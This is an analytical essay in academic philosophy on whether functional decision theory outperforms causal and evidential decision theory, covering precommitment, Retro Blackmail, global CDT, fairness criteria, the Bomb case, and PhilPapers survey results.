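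The other accused texts handle self-modification at least as well. Soares and Fallenstein ask why programmers should work on decision theory at all if an intelligent system would want to repair its own way of deciding, and they answer at length. They also note that, under CDT, a designer should build agents that refuse blackmail, even though an agent who has already received the threat should pay. Self-modification was the main subject of the first of Soares's 2014 posts. If the offer of the two bonds comes from *Timeless Decision Theory*, the oldest of the texts, then that text already relied on the same idea in 2010.

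### The rule a CDT agent would adopt

Yudkowsky and Soares, citing Arntzenius as well as Soares and Fallenstein, say that a CDT agent who could rewrite her own decision rule would stop using CDT for future problems but keep using it for any Newcomblike problem already under way. On their account, she would not become a one-boxer in every case.

| Date | Event | What a rule adopted on 1 June can affect |
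|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The first predictor studies her and fills one pair of boxes | Nothing, since the boxes are already full or empty |
| 1 June | She may rewrite her decision rule | |
| 1 September | The second predictor studies her and fills another pair | What this predictor finds, and so what she puts in the box |
| 1 December | She chooses from both pairs | How much she takes from each |

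On 1 June, the agent treats the March boxes as she would if they were in front of her. Whatever they contain, a rule of taking both gets her $1,000 more than a rule of taking only the opaque one. The contents of the September boxes depend on the rule she adopts now. She expects $990,000 from them if her rule is to take only the opaque box, and $11,000 if it is to take both. Her best new rule is therefore to take both March boxes but only the opaque September box. In December the two pairs may look identical, but she will still treat them differently because of when they were filled.

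Soares and Fallenstein state the argument in general form: at a time t, a CDT agent should rewrite itself to choose from then on whatever would have been best according to causal reasoning as of t. Their example is an AI system that will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The system may rewrite itself at time 1. Someone copies it at time 2, each copy may rewrite itself at time 3, and they play at time 4.

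At time 1, any change the system makes to itself will pass to the copy. It will get 2 if it makes itself cooperate and 1 if it keeps using CDT, so it changes. If it misses that chance, it won't change at time 3, because by then it regards the other copy's behaviour as independent of its own. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. The system's preferences are the same as at time 1, but fewer of the things it cares about depend causally on what it does at time 3.

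The benefit of precommitment therefore depends on what the predictor examined and when. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. Once she is born, she cannot influence the prediction, so CDT recommends two-boxing at every point in her life.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the same problem with a case they call Retro Blackmail. A researcher has a copy of an AI system's original program and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident of being paid. After he has taken the copy, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the system gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay.

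Soares and Fallenstein think the system clearly should rewrite itself. The researcher could predict from the old program that it would do so, and he would leave the virus alone. But a CDT system declines, because it reasons that his forecast depends on the old program, which nothing it does now can change. If he forecasts that it will pay, the virus is coming anyway, and it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. They add in a footnote that a system sure of being blackmailed might even spend $49 million to avoid the rewrite, because it expects to save $50 million by being free to give in.

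A committed two-boxer will not find this alarming, because rewriting the program is related to the researcher's forecast in the same way that one-boxing is related to the predictor's forecast in Newcomb's problem. But the case shows that "she would simply change her rule" is an incomplete defence. A CDT agent who rewrites herself does not become an FDT agent, and she still loses to anyone who obtained her old program.

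Soares and Fallenstein also consider how the agent could get the benefits of a bond without posting one. She could ask which policy would have been best, rather than which act is best now, and then do what that policy prescribes for what she has observed. An agent who chose policies by causal reasoning would refuse to pay an ordinary blackmailer, who would then not have threatened her. But she would still pay in Retro Blackmail. To avoid that, she must also suppose that every copy of her decision algorithm gives the same output, which is what separates FDT from CDT.

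A further difficulty is that the agent may not know which problems she will face. Spohn thinks she should bind herself to one-boxing anyway, in case she ever meets Newcomb's predictor. Schwarz disagrees and offers a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the opaque box only if the demon judges that the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, so if the demon has judged correctly, committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and committed two-boxers with $1,001,000. If both predictors are 99% accurate, a commitment to one-boxing gains $979,000 in the original problem and loses $980,000 in the Revenge, so it is worthwhile only if the agent thinks the original at least about as likely as the Revenge. One reader replied to Schwarz that people reward each other for being trustworthy every day, whereas vengeful demons are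 rare. This empirical claim may be true, but a CDT agent would have to believe it before she changed her rule.

### From "CDT would replace itself" to "CDT is wrong"

The critics are right about the facts of binding, then, but their inference from those facts is more doubtful. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. They point out that binding oneself takes foresight and often money, while an FDT agent just does what she would have bound herself to do. They also expect the correct decision theory to recommend its own use. If a theory tells agents to abandon it as soon as possible, they say, it deserves credit for exposing its own flaws but is not a strong candidate for the true account of rational choice.

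Yudkowsky and Soares need a further argument for the first step. A causal decision theorist who recommends signing a bond in the desert does so because signing it causes the driver to believe the agent. That reason doesn't extend to the unforced payment, because behaving in the city as though she had signed a bond doesn't cause the driver to believe anything.

Calling CDT "inconsistent over time" also needs some care, because on one natural test it is the more consistent of the two standard theories. Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, proposes that a rational agent should not be able to foresee that new evidence will make her regret her decision. In his example, a Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, box A holds $10 or nothing and box B always holds $1. Mary types her choice into a computer, then sees what is in the boxes before anyone acts on her instructions. He supposes that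 by then she isn't completely sure what she typed.

If Mary follows EDT, she values taking only box A at 0.9 × $10 = $9 and taking both at 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2, so she types "A". Yet she knows that whatever she sees, taking both will then look $1 better. If she follows CDT, taking both looks $1 better both before and after she sees the contents. Arntzenius counts this in CDT's favour. He does think that CDT agents must regret their decisions in unstable cases such as the Psychopath Button, and he recommends the deliberational version for those cases. The hitchhiker's problem differs from both in that she just wishes she had fewer options. Her opinion of voluntary payment was unfavourable all along, and new evidence doesn't change it.

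Philosophers had already argued about whether that wish discredits a theory. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne found cases in which standard decision theory leads agents who can't bind themselves to choose disastrous sequences of acts. They argued that if a rule leads to disaster only when the agent can't bind herself, the disaster should not count against the rule. If they are right, the hitchhiker case is no objection to CDT or EDT, since the hitchhiker fares badly only because she can't bind herself. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, finds that the principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. Schwarz is "somewhat sympathetic" to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's conclusion that an ideally rational agent needs a capacity to bind herself. But a woman dying in the desert usually has no way to bind herself, and it would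 be strange to call her irrational for that.

The demand that a theory recommend its own use can't be right without some restriction. Suppose an eccentric pays $1,000,000 to anyone who spends an afternoon choosing whatever comes first in the alphabet. Every theory that tells agents to seek money, including FDT, would tell them to take the offer, and that doesn't refute any of these theories. Schwarz makes a similar point about someone who gives bad options to anyone who uses FDT. An engineer who expected such a person would be wise not to build an FDT agent, and an FDT agent warned in advance would have reason to rewrite herself.

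Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that these cases reward or punish a way of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor and Parfit's driver care only about what the agent will do. This difference is real, and it supports the strongest form of the self-endorsement argument, which is that CDT recommends its own replacement even when nobody cares how the agent reasons. The causal decision theorist can reply that the driver acts on a forecast, which the agent's later payment does not influence. The two sides have disagreed from the beginning about whether a rational agent should treat the forecast as depending on her payment.

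Passing the test wouldn't prove much either, since the rule "never change this rule, and otherwise choose alphabetically" would always recommend keeping itself. Yudkowsky and Soares seem aware that the precommitment argument isn't enough by itself, because they say its "teeth" come from the argument from utility. They add that they would plausibly endorse self-binding if it were what made agents better off. By their own account, then, the case depends on whether FDT agents do better and whether average winnings are the right measure.

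### Judging characters as well as acts

MacAskill thinks a causal decision theorist can accept most of what is attractive in FDT without giving up her theory. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he praises the rationalists for asking what sort of agent to be, a question that academic decision theorists tend to neglect. His proposal, "global" CDT, applies the causal standard to everything one might evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. In each category, the right option is the one with the best expected consequences.

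MacAskill's example is the prisoner's dilemma. The right act is to defect (assuming that the other player would spend the money badly), but the right sort of person to be may be one who cooperates, if the player will face more such dilemmas, if her past conduct affects which opportunities she gets, or if others can tell what she is like. Similarly, he says that the right act for the hitchhiker, once in the city, is to keep the $1,000, but that in the desert it is better to be someone who will pay, because the driver can see this and will rescue her. He rejects the phrase "rational irrationality" for such cases because the rational disposition and the irrational act that results from it are different things, so there is no contradiction.

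Global CDT handles the hitchhiker case well, and it explains why a CDT agent would want the bond. It is less help to someone already in the city and deciding what to do. If she works out which act is right and does it, she lacks the character that would have saved her, but if she has that character, she pays, which is the wrong act under global CDT. MacAskill can accept this because he distinguishes criteria of rightness from decision procedures. He says he is very glad that he doesn't run CDT, EDT or FDT himself, since no brain could do the calculations.

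In his comments on the *Critique*, Demski argues that MacAskill concedes more than he realises by accepting global CDT. Global CDT can evaluate an algorithm's output for a given input. Changing that output would change both what the agent does and what a predictor running the same algorithm forecasts, so global CDT would give the highest rating to the outputs that FDT recommends. Demski makes this point about another of MacAskill's cases, but it applies equally to a driver who simulates her passenger. He is puzzled that someone who accepts global CDT can see no clear sense in which FDT achieves more.

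Demski also objects to keeping the levels apart. He thinks the best decision procedures should follow the best policies, which should take the best actions, and that carefully distinguishing them only makes this argument clearer. He says that if an agent could choose a procedure for later problems, CDT and EDT would often favour FDT by their own standards, while FDT would favour itself. He is confident only that CDT and EDT are not stable in this way. He writes that FDT "may not be the only" theory that is, and expresses some doubt about whether it fully is, though people sometimes remember him as claiming that only FDT endorses itself.

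That much is correct about CDT, but Soares and Fallenstein's analysis suggests a qualification to the rest. A CDT agent would choose the dated rule, which agrees with FDT about the September boxes but not the March ones, so her choice only weakly supports FDT as a whole. Demski's claim, which he limits to later problems, is roughly right. MacAskill would reply that he sees no reason why the levels must agree, and Demski's comment mostly asserts that they should, with little argument.

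Schwarz's remedy is to change what the agent cares about while keeping her decision theory. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, Twinky and her clone each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish Twinky confesses. But suppose she minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if Twinky stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is much better in the first case and no worse in the second, so she stays silent on purely causal grounds.

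In Schwarz's blackmail example, Stormy threatens to reveal Donald's indiscretion. If Donald is proud enough to prefer ruining both of them to giving in, refusing is his best option under CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. Schwarz observes that FDT agents rarely face blackmail, but neither do "CDT agents with a vengeful streak". He says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. That agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

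The same approach works for the hitchhiker. If breaking a promise would bother her more than losing $1,000, she pays in the city, and she can truthfully say in the desert that she will. This is probably a good description of why real people pay their debts to strangers. But as a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, it changes the problem, because they use dollars to stand for everything the agent values. They asked about a passenger who loses the full $1,000 by paying, and a passenger who hates breaking promises loses less than that.

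Changing an agent's preferences has drawbacks for a designer. A vengeful agent that receives a threat will accept the damage because it wants to, and it may want revenge even when nobody was trying to predict it. Soares and Fallenstein treat an agent's preferences and its way of evaluating alternatives as separate things a designer has to get right. Schwarz in effect adjusts the preferences to make up for the results of causal reasoning. That might work very well in practice, and it shows that successful agents need not follow FDT, but it leaves open how an agent with fixed, selfish preferences should choose.

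### Earlier theories of commitment

Schwarz has a related complaint about scholarship. He thinks FDT is very similar to two earlier theories, Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and the one David Gauthier put forward in *Morals by Agreement*. "Neither is mentioned", Schwarz writes, and he asks for an explanation of how FDT relates to them. Fisher and Gauthier were also responding to cases like blackmail and the twins' dilemma. Gauthier argued that it is rational to become disposed to keep agreements with others who have the same disposition, and then to act on that disposition even when one would gain by breaking the agreement.

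In the opening section of the public version, Yudkowsky and Soares list six writers who had explored "ideas reminiscent of FDT", including Gauthier (for a 1994 work) and Meacham (for his 2010 article). Schwarz was describing the manuscript he refereed, so he may have been right about it. The list omits Fisher and Edward McClennen, whose *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) is another related work. McClennen defended "resolute" agents, who adopt a plan and then carry it out because they adopted it. Schwarz counts him among those who have in effect argued that binding would protect certain agents from a sure loss.

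Schwarz's second request, for an explanation, is stronger. Readers can't learn what Gauthier or Meacham proposed from a list of names. Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT "entirely new" shortly before the list, then describe their contribution more modestly as a single simple rule that makes special adjustments for each problem unnecessary. Three years earlier, Soares and Fallenstein had explained slightly more. They credited Gauthier with advocating the choice of whole policies, said that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had applied the idea to an infinite decision problem, and described Meacham's procedure as similar to the "updateless" theory that Wei Dai had proposed on LessWrong in 2009.

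Schwarz reconstructs the resemblance between these theories as a series of steps, beginning with an agent who binds herself before a particular prediction. She might then bind herself in advance against every such problem, and blindly make the choices that successful agents make. Finally, she might make those choices deliberately, because agents who do well are disposed to make them. Schwarz places Fisher's theory, FDT and the "cohesive expected utility theory" that Meacham considered at this last stage.

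But FDT also differs from a theory of commitment, and a fuller discussion would have helped Yudkowsky and Soares show how. A theory that asks what the agent would have wanted to bind herself to needs an earlier moment when binding would have helped. An agent who judges binding by its causal effects has no such moment in her life if a predictor read her DNA at birth, and none after her program exists in Retro Blackmail. An FDT agent doesn't need one, provided that the predictor's forecast depends on the function she is computing. FDT has no account of how to draw its graphs, so it leaves unsettled, among other things, whether a forecast from DNA depends on that function.

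## Whether it is fair to say that causal decision theory loses

Yudkowsky and Soares say their main case for FDT is that it performs much better than its rivals in various dilemmas. They write that FDT "outperforms both CDT and EDT" in cases where agents act on predictions of each other's decisions, and later that "FDT works where CDT and EDT fail." Schwarz objects that this is "not at all obvious", because it depends partly on how one measures performance. He also denies that philosophers commonly agree that CDT and EDT are both faulty. The two sides accept the same figures for Newcomb's problem, so the charge depends on whether those figures show that CDT loses.

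### Two ways to keep score

Suppose 200 people face Newcomb's problem. Half take one box, half take two, and the predictor is right about 99 people in each group.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 one-boxers | 99 people get $1,000,000 | 1 person gets nothing | $990,000 |
| 100 two-boxers | 1 person gets $1,001,000 | 99 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

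One-boxers win by $979,000 if we average over everyone who made the same choice. If we instead compare people who faced the same box, two-boxers got $1,000 more, whether the box was full or empty. One-boxers have the higher average only because they had nearly all the full boxes.

Neither way of scoring the choices in Newcomb's problem is neutral between the theories. Averaging the payoffs of everyone who made the same choice lets the proportion of full boxes vary with the choice, as EDT and FDT do when they evaluate an act. Comparing people who faced the same box holds its contents fixed, as CDT does. MacAskill makes this point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. A causal decision theorist thinks two-boxing has the higher expected utility, so telling her that one-boxing "gets more utility" just contradicts her.

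Yudkowsky and Soares can't always judge decision theories by simple average payoffs either. In their smoking lesion case, smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. People with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time, and people without it 1% of the time. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 95% of those people smoke, compared with 5% of the others. Smokers then average $60,000 and abstainers $941,000. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT, which recommends smoking, outperforms EDT here. They are comparing people with the same chance of having the lesion, among whom smokers average $1,000 more.

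They treat the cases differently because the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion doesn't. That may be a good reason, but it is also the central idea of FDT. A causal decision theorist who doubts that this difference matters will not accept a score that depends on it.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long asked two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis used the question, "Why Ain'cha Rich?", as the title of a 1981 article. Causal decision theorists usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. Gibbard and Harper gave this answer in 1978, and Joyce defended it in 1999. On this view, two-boxers end up poorer because the predictor left them less money, and taking both boxes was still the best choice they had.

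Joyce's version of the problem makes this answer easier to accept. The philosopher Preston Greene quotes it in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), which defends judging theories by their results. On Monday, a rich psychologist offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He tells you that last Friday he deposited $1,000,000 in your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept it. Refusing the bill won't change your balance. People who refuse it usually turn out to be millionaires, but each of them would have had $1,000 more if they had accepted.

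Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this answer, calling it the standard defence of two-boxing. They return to it near the end of their paper, where they cite Gibbard and Harper as well as Lewis. They also strengthen it with their own example, "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make people who follow this rule rich, but that wouldn't make the rule rational.

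They have three replies. First, they argue that EDT's poor results in the smoking lesion are independent evidence that it is irrational, and that alphabetical decision theory does badly almost everywhere, but that nobody has shown anything similar about FDT. Second, they say that "this problem rewards irrationality" can't stand alone as an argument against a new theory, because the dispute is about whether one-boxing is rational. Third, they say that Newcomb's problem "doesn't punish rational agents; it punishes two-boxers," and that of the two predictors, only the alphabetical one responds to how people decide.

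The second reply is correct but doesn't refute much. Causal decision theorists argue for two-boxing because it pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. They bring in the remark about irrationality afterwards, to explain why two-boxers end up poorer. Greene agrees with the third reply that Newcomb's predictor does not reward people for being irrational. But he reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis as making a weaker claim, that the predictor rewards a predicted choice which happens to be irrational. A causal decision theorist who holds this can agree that the problem punishes two-boxers. Greene thinks she should accept, without playing it down, that rational agents sometimes end up worse off.

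### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory can win everywhere. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, or to everyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and FDT agents would miss out. They therefore limit their claim to "fair problems", in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in the dilemma at hand. They would agree that a CDT agent had been treated unfairly if the predictor scanned his brain and punished him for following CDT. A LessWrong primer, *Decision Theories*, defends Newcomb's problem similarly, arguing that the outcome depends on the act the predictor simulates, not on the process that produced it.

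Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means what would happen if the agent acted differently, a causal decision theorist will deny that Newcomb's problem is fair. The outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which is "entirely outside her control". Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents achieve more in the long run in many, though not all, fair problems, but he considers that reading peculiar and "tailored to FDT".

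Yudkowsky and Soares partly admit the difficulty. In a footnote, they imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts the way a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, would act. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl, their CDT agent, may win. The punishment depends only on what people do, so the game seems to pass their test for fairness, yet they consider it unfair to Fiona. They suggest comparing her result with Carl's in a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Carl, but they don't know how to construct such counterparts in general. In their conclusion, they say they would like a formal criterion of fairness and don't yet know whether FDT is optimal or even "what optimality consists in".

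MacAskill calls it "a pretty weak argument" to say that a theory does best in a class of problems one can't define. He also collects passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares seem to measure different things, including average utility when an agent faces a dilemma repeatedly, utility "in practice", and utility in possible worlds other than the agent's own. In one passage, they say everyone should agree that hearing that a beloved daughter follows FDT would be great news. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in, since he would want her to follow something else if people burned FDT agents at the stake. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that world unfair, so the example mainly shows how much their claim for FDT depends on the word "fair", which is undefined.

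Which agents do better in their blackmail case, where the blackmailer is almost always right about who will pay, also depends on the measure. CDT agents always get the letter and pay $1,000, while FDT agents rarely get it and lose $900 on average. But among agents who get the letter, FDT agents lose $1,000,000 each and CDT agents lose $1,000.

In a comment on his post, Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better as a population. He prefers to compare how well the theories do across many different problems, ignoring how the agent came to face them. By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better. He adds that he can't prove his test is the better one, and this part of the argument remains unsettled.

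Another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, complicates even the comparison of populations. An agent is wondering whether to have children. She knows having them would make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than not exist. She has reason to think her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, she would probably not exist, so under FDT she should have them. Schwarz says FDT agents in this situation have much worse lives than CDT agents. One reader replied that following FDT makes an agent more likely to exist. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether one averages over the people who exist or over everyone who might have existed.

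### Expected utility by the prior

Demski offers a more exact standard in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He states it for updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's relative of FDT, in which the agent chooses a whole policy. Demski takes "UDT gets the most utility" to mean that the policy UDT chooses has the highest expected utility under the prior, the probabilities that describe the problem before the agent observes anything.

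MacAskill's best-known counterexample to FDT, Bomb, shows what difference this makes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, while Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

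FDT tells the agent to take Left. MacAskill says this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what each act will bring should choose the one that brings the most. But suppose the policies are judged by the probabilities before she sees the note, and that the simulated agent saw the same note. If her policy is to take Right on reading it, she will almost always pay $100. If her policy is to take Left anyway, she will almost always find no bomb and pay nothing, but she will burn once in a trillion trillion cases. Left is then the better policy unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion.

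Demski therefore doesn't find the recommendation bizarre. He thinks a problem's mention of other possible outcomes is a reason to count them, so the dispute is partly about what a decision problem is. MacAskill answers that the prior is a poor guide once the agent knows more. Suppose her prior is that she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus, but she has since tasted both and prefers hummus. She should obviously choose hummus, but he thinks Demski's standard favours avocado. Demski replies that the standard applies to policies, and that "choose whichever you turn out to like" does better by the prior than "always choose avocado". His reply works against the sandwich example but doesn't help with Bomb, where the best policy differs from the best response to the evidence.

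MacAskill also finds it striking that Yudkowsky and Soares never mention this standard. Demski explains that they focused on cases where uncertainty about logic makes the prior itself unclear. He claims that UDT is optimal in a straightforward sense only for single-player games set out as a sequence of moves, not for games with several players or uncertainty about logic.

Even in simple cases, Demski's standard doesn't decide between one-boxing and two-boxing. In the original Newcomb's problem, the agent has seen nothing that bears on the contents of the opaque box, so a causal decision theorist can also evaluate policies by the prior. If she holds the prediction fixed while she compares them, two-boxing still yields $1,000 more. One-boxing does better only if the prediction changes with the policy, so Demski's standard, though much clearer than "fair", needs the same assumption to favor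 one-boxing.

### Philosophers who argue from success

The appeal to results did not originate with MIRI. Ahmed, who defends EDT, devoted a chapter to the "Why Ain'cha Rich?" argument in a 2018 collection he edited (Ahmed, in *Newcomb's Problem*). In the same collection, Greene traces the idea that being rational should benefit the agent through Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham. He calls theories built on this idea "success-first" and says that many theorists are deeply suspicious of them.

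Greene compares decision theory to drug testing. To learn what a drug does, a researcher varies the drug and keeps everything else the same. In decision theory, the experiment is a thought experiment, and the researcher has to choose what to vary. If she varies the act and holds constant whatever the act can't affect, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If she varies the decision theory people follow, early enough to affect the prediction, one-boxing theories do far better. An evidential decision theorist would vary the act but leave the prediction uncontrolled, which measures what Ahmed calls the act's "foreseeable actual expected return".

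Varying the theory also gives a sensible result in the smoking lesion case. If people's theories have no effect on who gets the lesion, then on the figures used above, half of each group has it. A group that always smokes averages $501,000, compared with $500,000 for a group that never smokes. Greene's test therefore favours both smoking and one-boxing, without relying on FDT's idea of dependence. The test is the best support available for what Yudkowsky and Soares say about performance.

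Greene's more careful version of their fairness condition requires that the agent have accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate, and that the reward not essentially refer to the theory she uses. He says a demon who kills followers of CDT is no more relevant to the theory's merits than poisoning everyone who takes a flu drug is to whether the drug works. The game that punishes anyone who acts like Fiona still seems to meet his condition, because it refers to Fiona's theory and not to the player's.

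But Greene's test doesn't vindicate FDT as a whole. If the prediction was made before the agent was born, no theory she adopts can affect it, and he says an experiment on such a case would tell us about whatever produced the agent, not about her rationality. He suspects that no theory does best in every appropriate test. A causal decision theorist can also accept all his results and reply that her question was about acts. Greene argues for testing theories instead because it is odd to count an agent's rationality as a hindrance once we have set aside her abilities, false beliefs and bad luck, but two-boxers have always accepted that oddity.

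### Losses that causal decision theory need not suffer

In two of the examples in their conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares get CDT's advice wrong, whichever score one prefers. In the first, an agent can spend $1,000 to vote and will receive $1,000,000 if she and nine others all vote. They say that if everyone knows that everyone follows CDT, nobody will vote unless they are "already convinced" that the other nine will. But a CDT agent will vote if she thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that the other nine will. If she thinks each of them is independently 50% likely to vote, the chance that all nine do is 1 in 512, so voting is worth about $1,950 to her, well above its $1,000 cost. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that CDT doesn't guarantee cooperation here, because if all ten expect the others to stay at home, nobody will vote.

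In the second example, getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to the agent and takes a few dozen visits to the gym, and skipping a visit is worth $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Carl "will always avoid the gym" because today's visit is neither necessary nor sufficient for his later ones. Suppose he needs 36 visits and has exactly 36 chances. If he has made 35, the last will bring him $1,000,000 at a cost of $1,000, so he goes. He can foresee this at the 35th, so he goes then too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first visit, when he faces a total cost of $36,000. If he has more than 36 chances, he may skip some, but he has no reason to skip them all. People do fail to exercise, often because their preferences change from day to day, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't say that Carl's do.

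### How philosophers divide

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, ran the most recent large survey of opinion in 2020. In its *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question on Newcomb's problem accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% favoured one box, and 31% gave some other response. (The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer.) Another 714 skipped the question or said they didn't know the problem well enough.

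Specialists seem less divided, though the sample is small. According to the LessWrong post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of the 48 decision theorists who answered chose two boxes and 21% chose one.

The survey asked which choice people favored, not which theory they accepted, and some people defend two-boxing on evidential grounds or one-boxing on causal grounds. But presumably most two-boxers think that EDT gets the case wrong, and most one-boxers think that CDT does. Many philosophers therefore reject one theory's verdict, but Schwarz is right that this is different from agreeing that both theories fail, and the figures for specialists strengthen his point. However, two-boxing falls well short of a majority among philosophers in general, so calling it the settled view of the profession would also misrepresent the debate.

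## Words the two sides use differently

The two sides agree about who gets how much money in these cases, but they accuse each other of getting the theories wrong. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, attributes much of this to a "semantic disagreement" about what decision theory is for and what words like "right" mean. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026) quotes him in support of renaming the LessWrong theories. Many of the misunderstandings come from a few ordinary expressions that the two sides use differently.

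### "Decision theory"

Most philosophers use "decision theory" to mean a theory of which choices are rational. Bentham's Bulldog writes that decision theories "tell you what decisions are wise and sensible to make", and he thinks that programming an AI is a different subject. A reader named James used the term differently when he defended FDT in a 2022 comment on Schwarz's blog: "Take the decision theory, formalize it until you have a program". He proposed giving this program thought experiments, much as programmers run "unit tests" on new code, and scoring the strategies it returned. He claimed that only FDT passes every test.

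These two uses correspond to MacAskill's criteria of rightness and decision procedures. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he adds a distinction from moral philosophy between direct and indirect theories. A direct theory of acts judges an act by its own results, while an indirect theory judges it by whether it conforms to the best rules. Under an indirect theory, the right act may therefore have worse results than another available act. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be direct, and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly write as if FDT were indirect.

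He also argues that the best decision procedure depends on the facts, including what the person judging it knows. Suppose he only wants his daughter to do well, and she will face opaque boxes that a long-dead predictor filled. If he didn't know what was in them, he would hope that she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT, since two-boxing would get her $1,000 more.

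The double meaning led each side to make a mistaken charge. Schwarz had suggested that someone designing a successful agent should build a CDT agent who cares about others. James objected that this meant "abandoning having a standard by which to evaluate decision theories", because it changed the agent's goals to pass the test. But Schwarz was answering the engineer's question, and he didn't offer the design as evidence that CDT is the correct account of rationality. Bentham's Bulldog, on the other side, tells people who only want to program an AI not to claim they have a better decision theory than the philosophers'. That doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares, who subtitled their paper "A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" and meant their theory to compete with the philosophers' accounts of rationality. Their defenders therefore can't answer an objection about rationality by saying that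 FDT was only a design for machines.

### "If I were to take one box"

Schwarz illustrates the ambiguity with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. A fallible demon has filled them, and the agent can see $1,000 in the left-hand box and nothing in the right-hand one. In ordinary English, she would get nothing if she took only the right-hand box. Schwarz reads Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that she would get $1,000,000, because the demon would have foreseen her choice.

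Schwarz points out that this is a claim about what an English sentence means, so the long-run winnings of one-boxers can't support it. He allows that the sentence has a second, "backtracking" reading, which the philosopher Terry Horgan has discussed. If the predictor is very reliable, someone might say "if you took one box, you'd get a million" and mean that the predictor would have to have foreseen that choice. But Schwarz thinks the first reading is much more natural, especially when the predictor is less reliable.

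MacAskill avoids the problem by using a different symbol for each theory. He uses ordinary conditional probability for EDT and a backslash, as Joyce does, for CDT. For FDT he writes P(S † A), the probability that a state S would occur if the agent's algorithm output A, though he doesn't claim that the meaning of this notation is clear. With these symbols, a functional decision theorist and a causal decision theorist can give different numbers without contradicting each other.

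Without such symbols, FDT can look like a kind of CDT. Schwarz says that in much of the manuscript he refereed, Yudkowsky and Soares appear to define expected utility, as many causal decision theorists do, by what would happen if the agent chose each option. If so, they agree with Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Sobel, and Joyce about how to choose, and disagree only about what would happen if the agent took one box, which would make FDT a special case of CDT. "Causal" would then be a poor name for the whole family, since Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the relevant conditionals track causation. The philosopher John Collins has also argued that the name is a poor one.

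The blackmail case rules this reading out. It is trivially true that if an agent were to refuse a blackmailer, she would be refusing a blackmailer, so any theory of this family must evaluate refusal by situations in which she refuses. But FDT evaluates refusal mostly by situations in which no threat arrives, so there is nobody to refuse. Schwarz says this is also why FDT breaks a condition of Joyce's theorem. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem because their agent chooses a rule, and she can have a rule about blackmail without ever being blackmailed.

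Schwarz recommended that Yudkowsky and Soares drop every claim about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and speak only of supposing that FDT has a certain output. This was good advice, because following it would have removed one apparent disagreement with CDT without weakening FDT.

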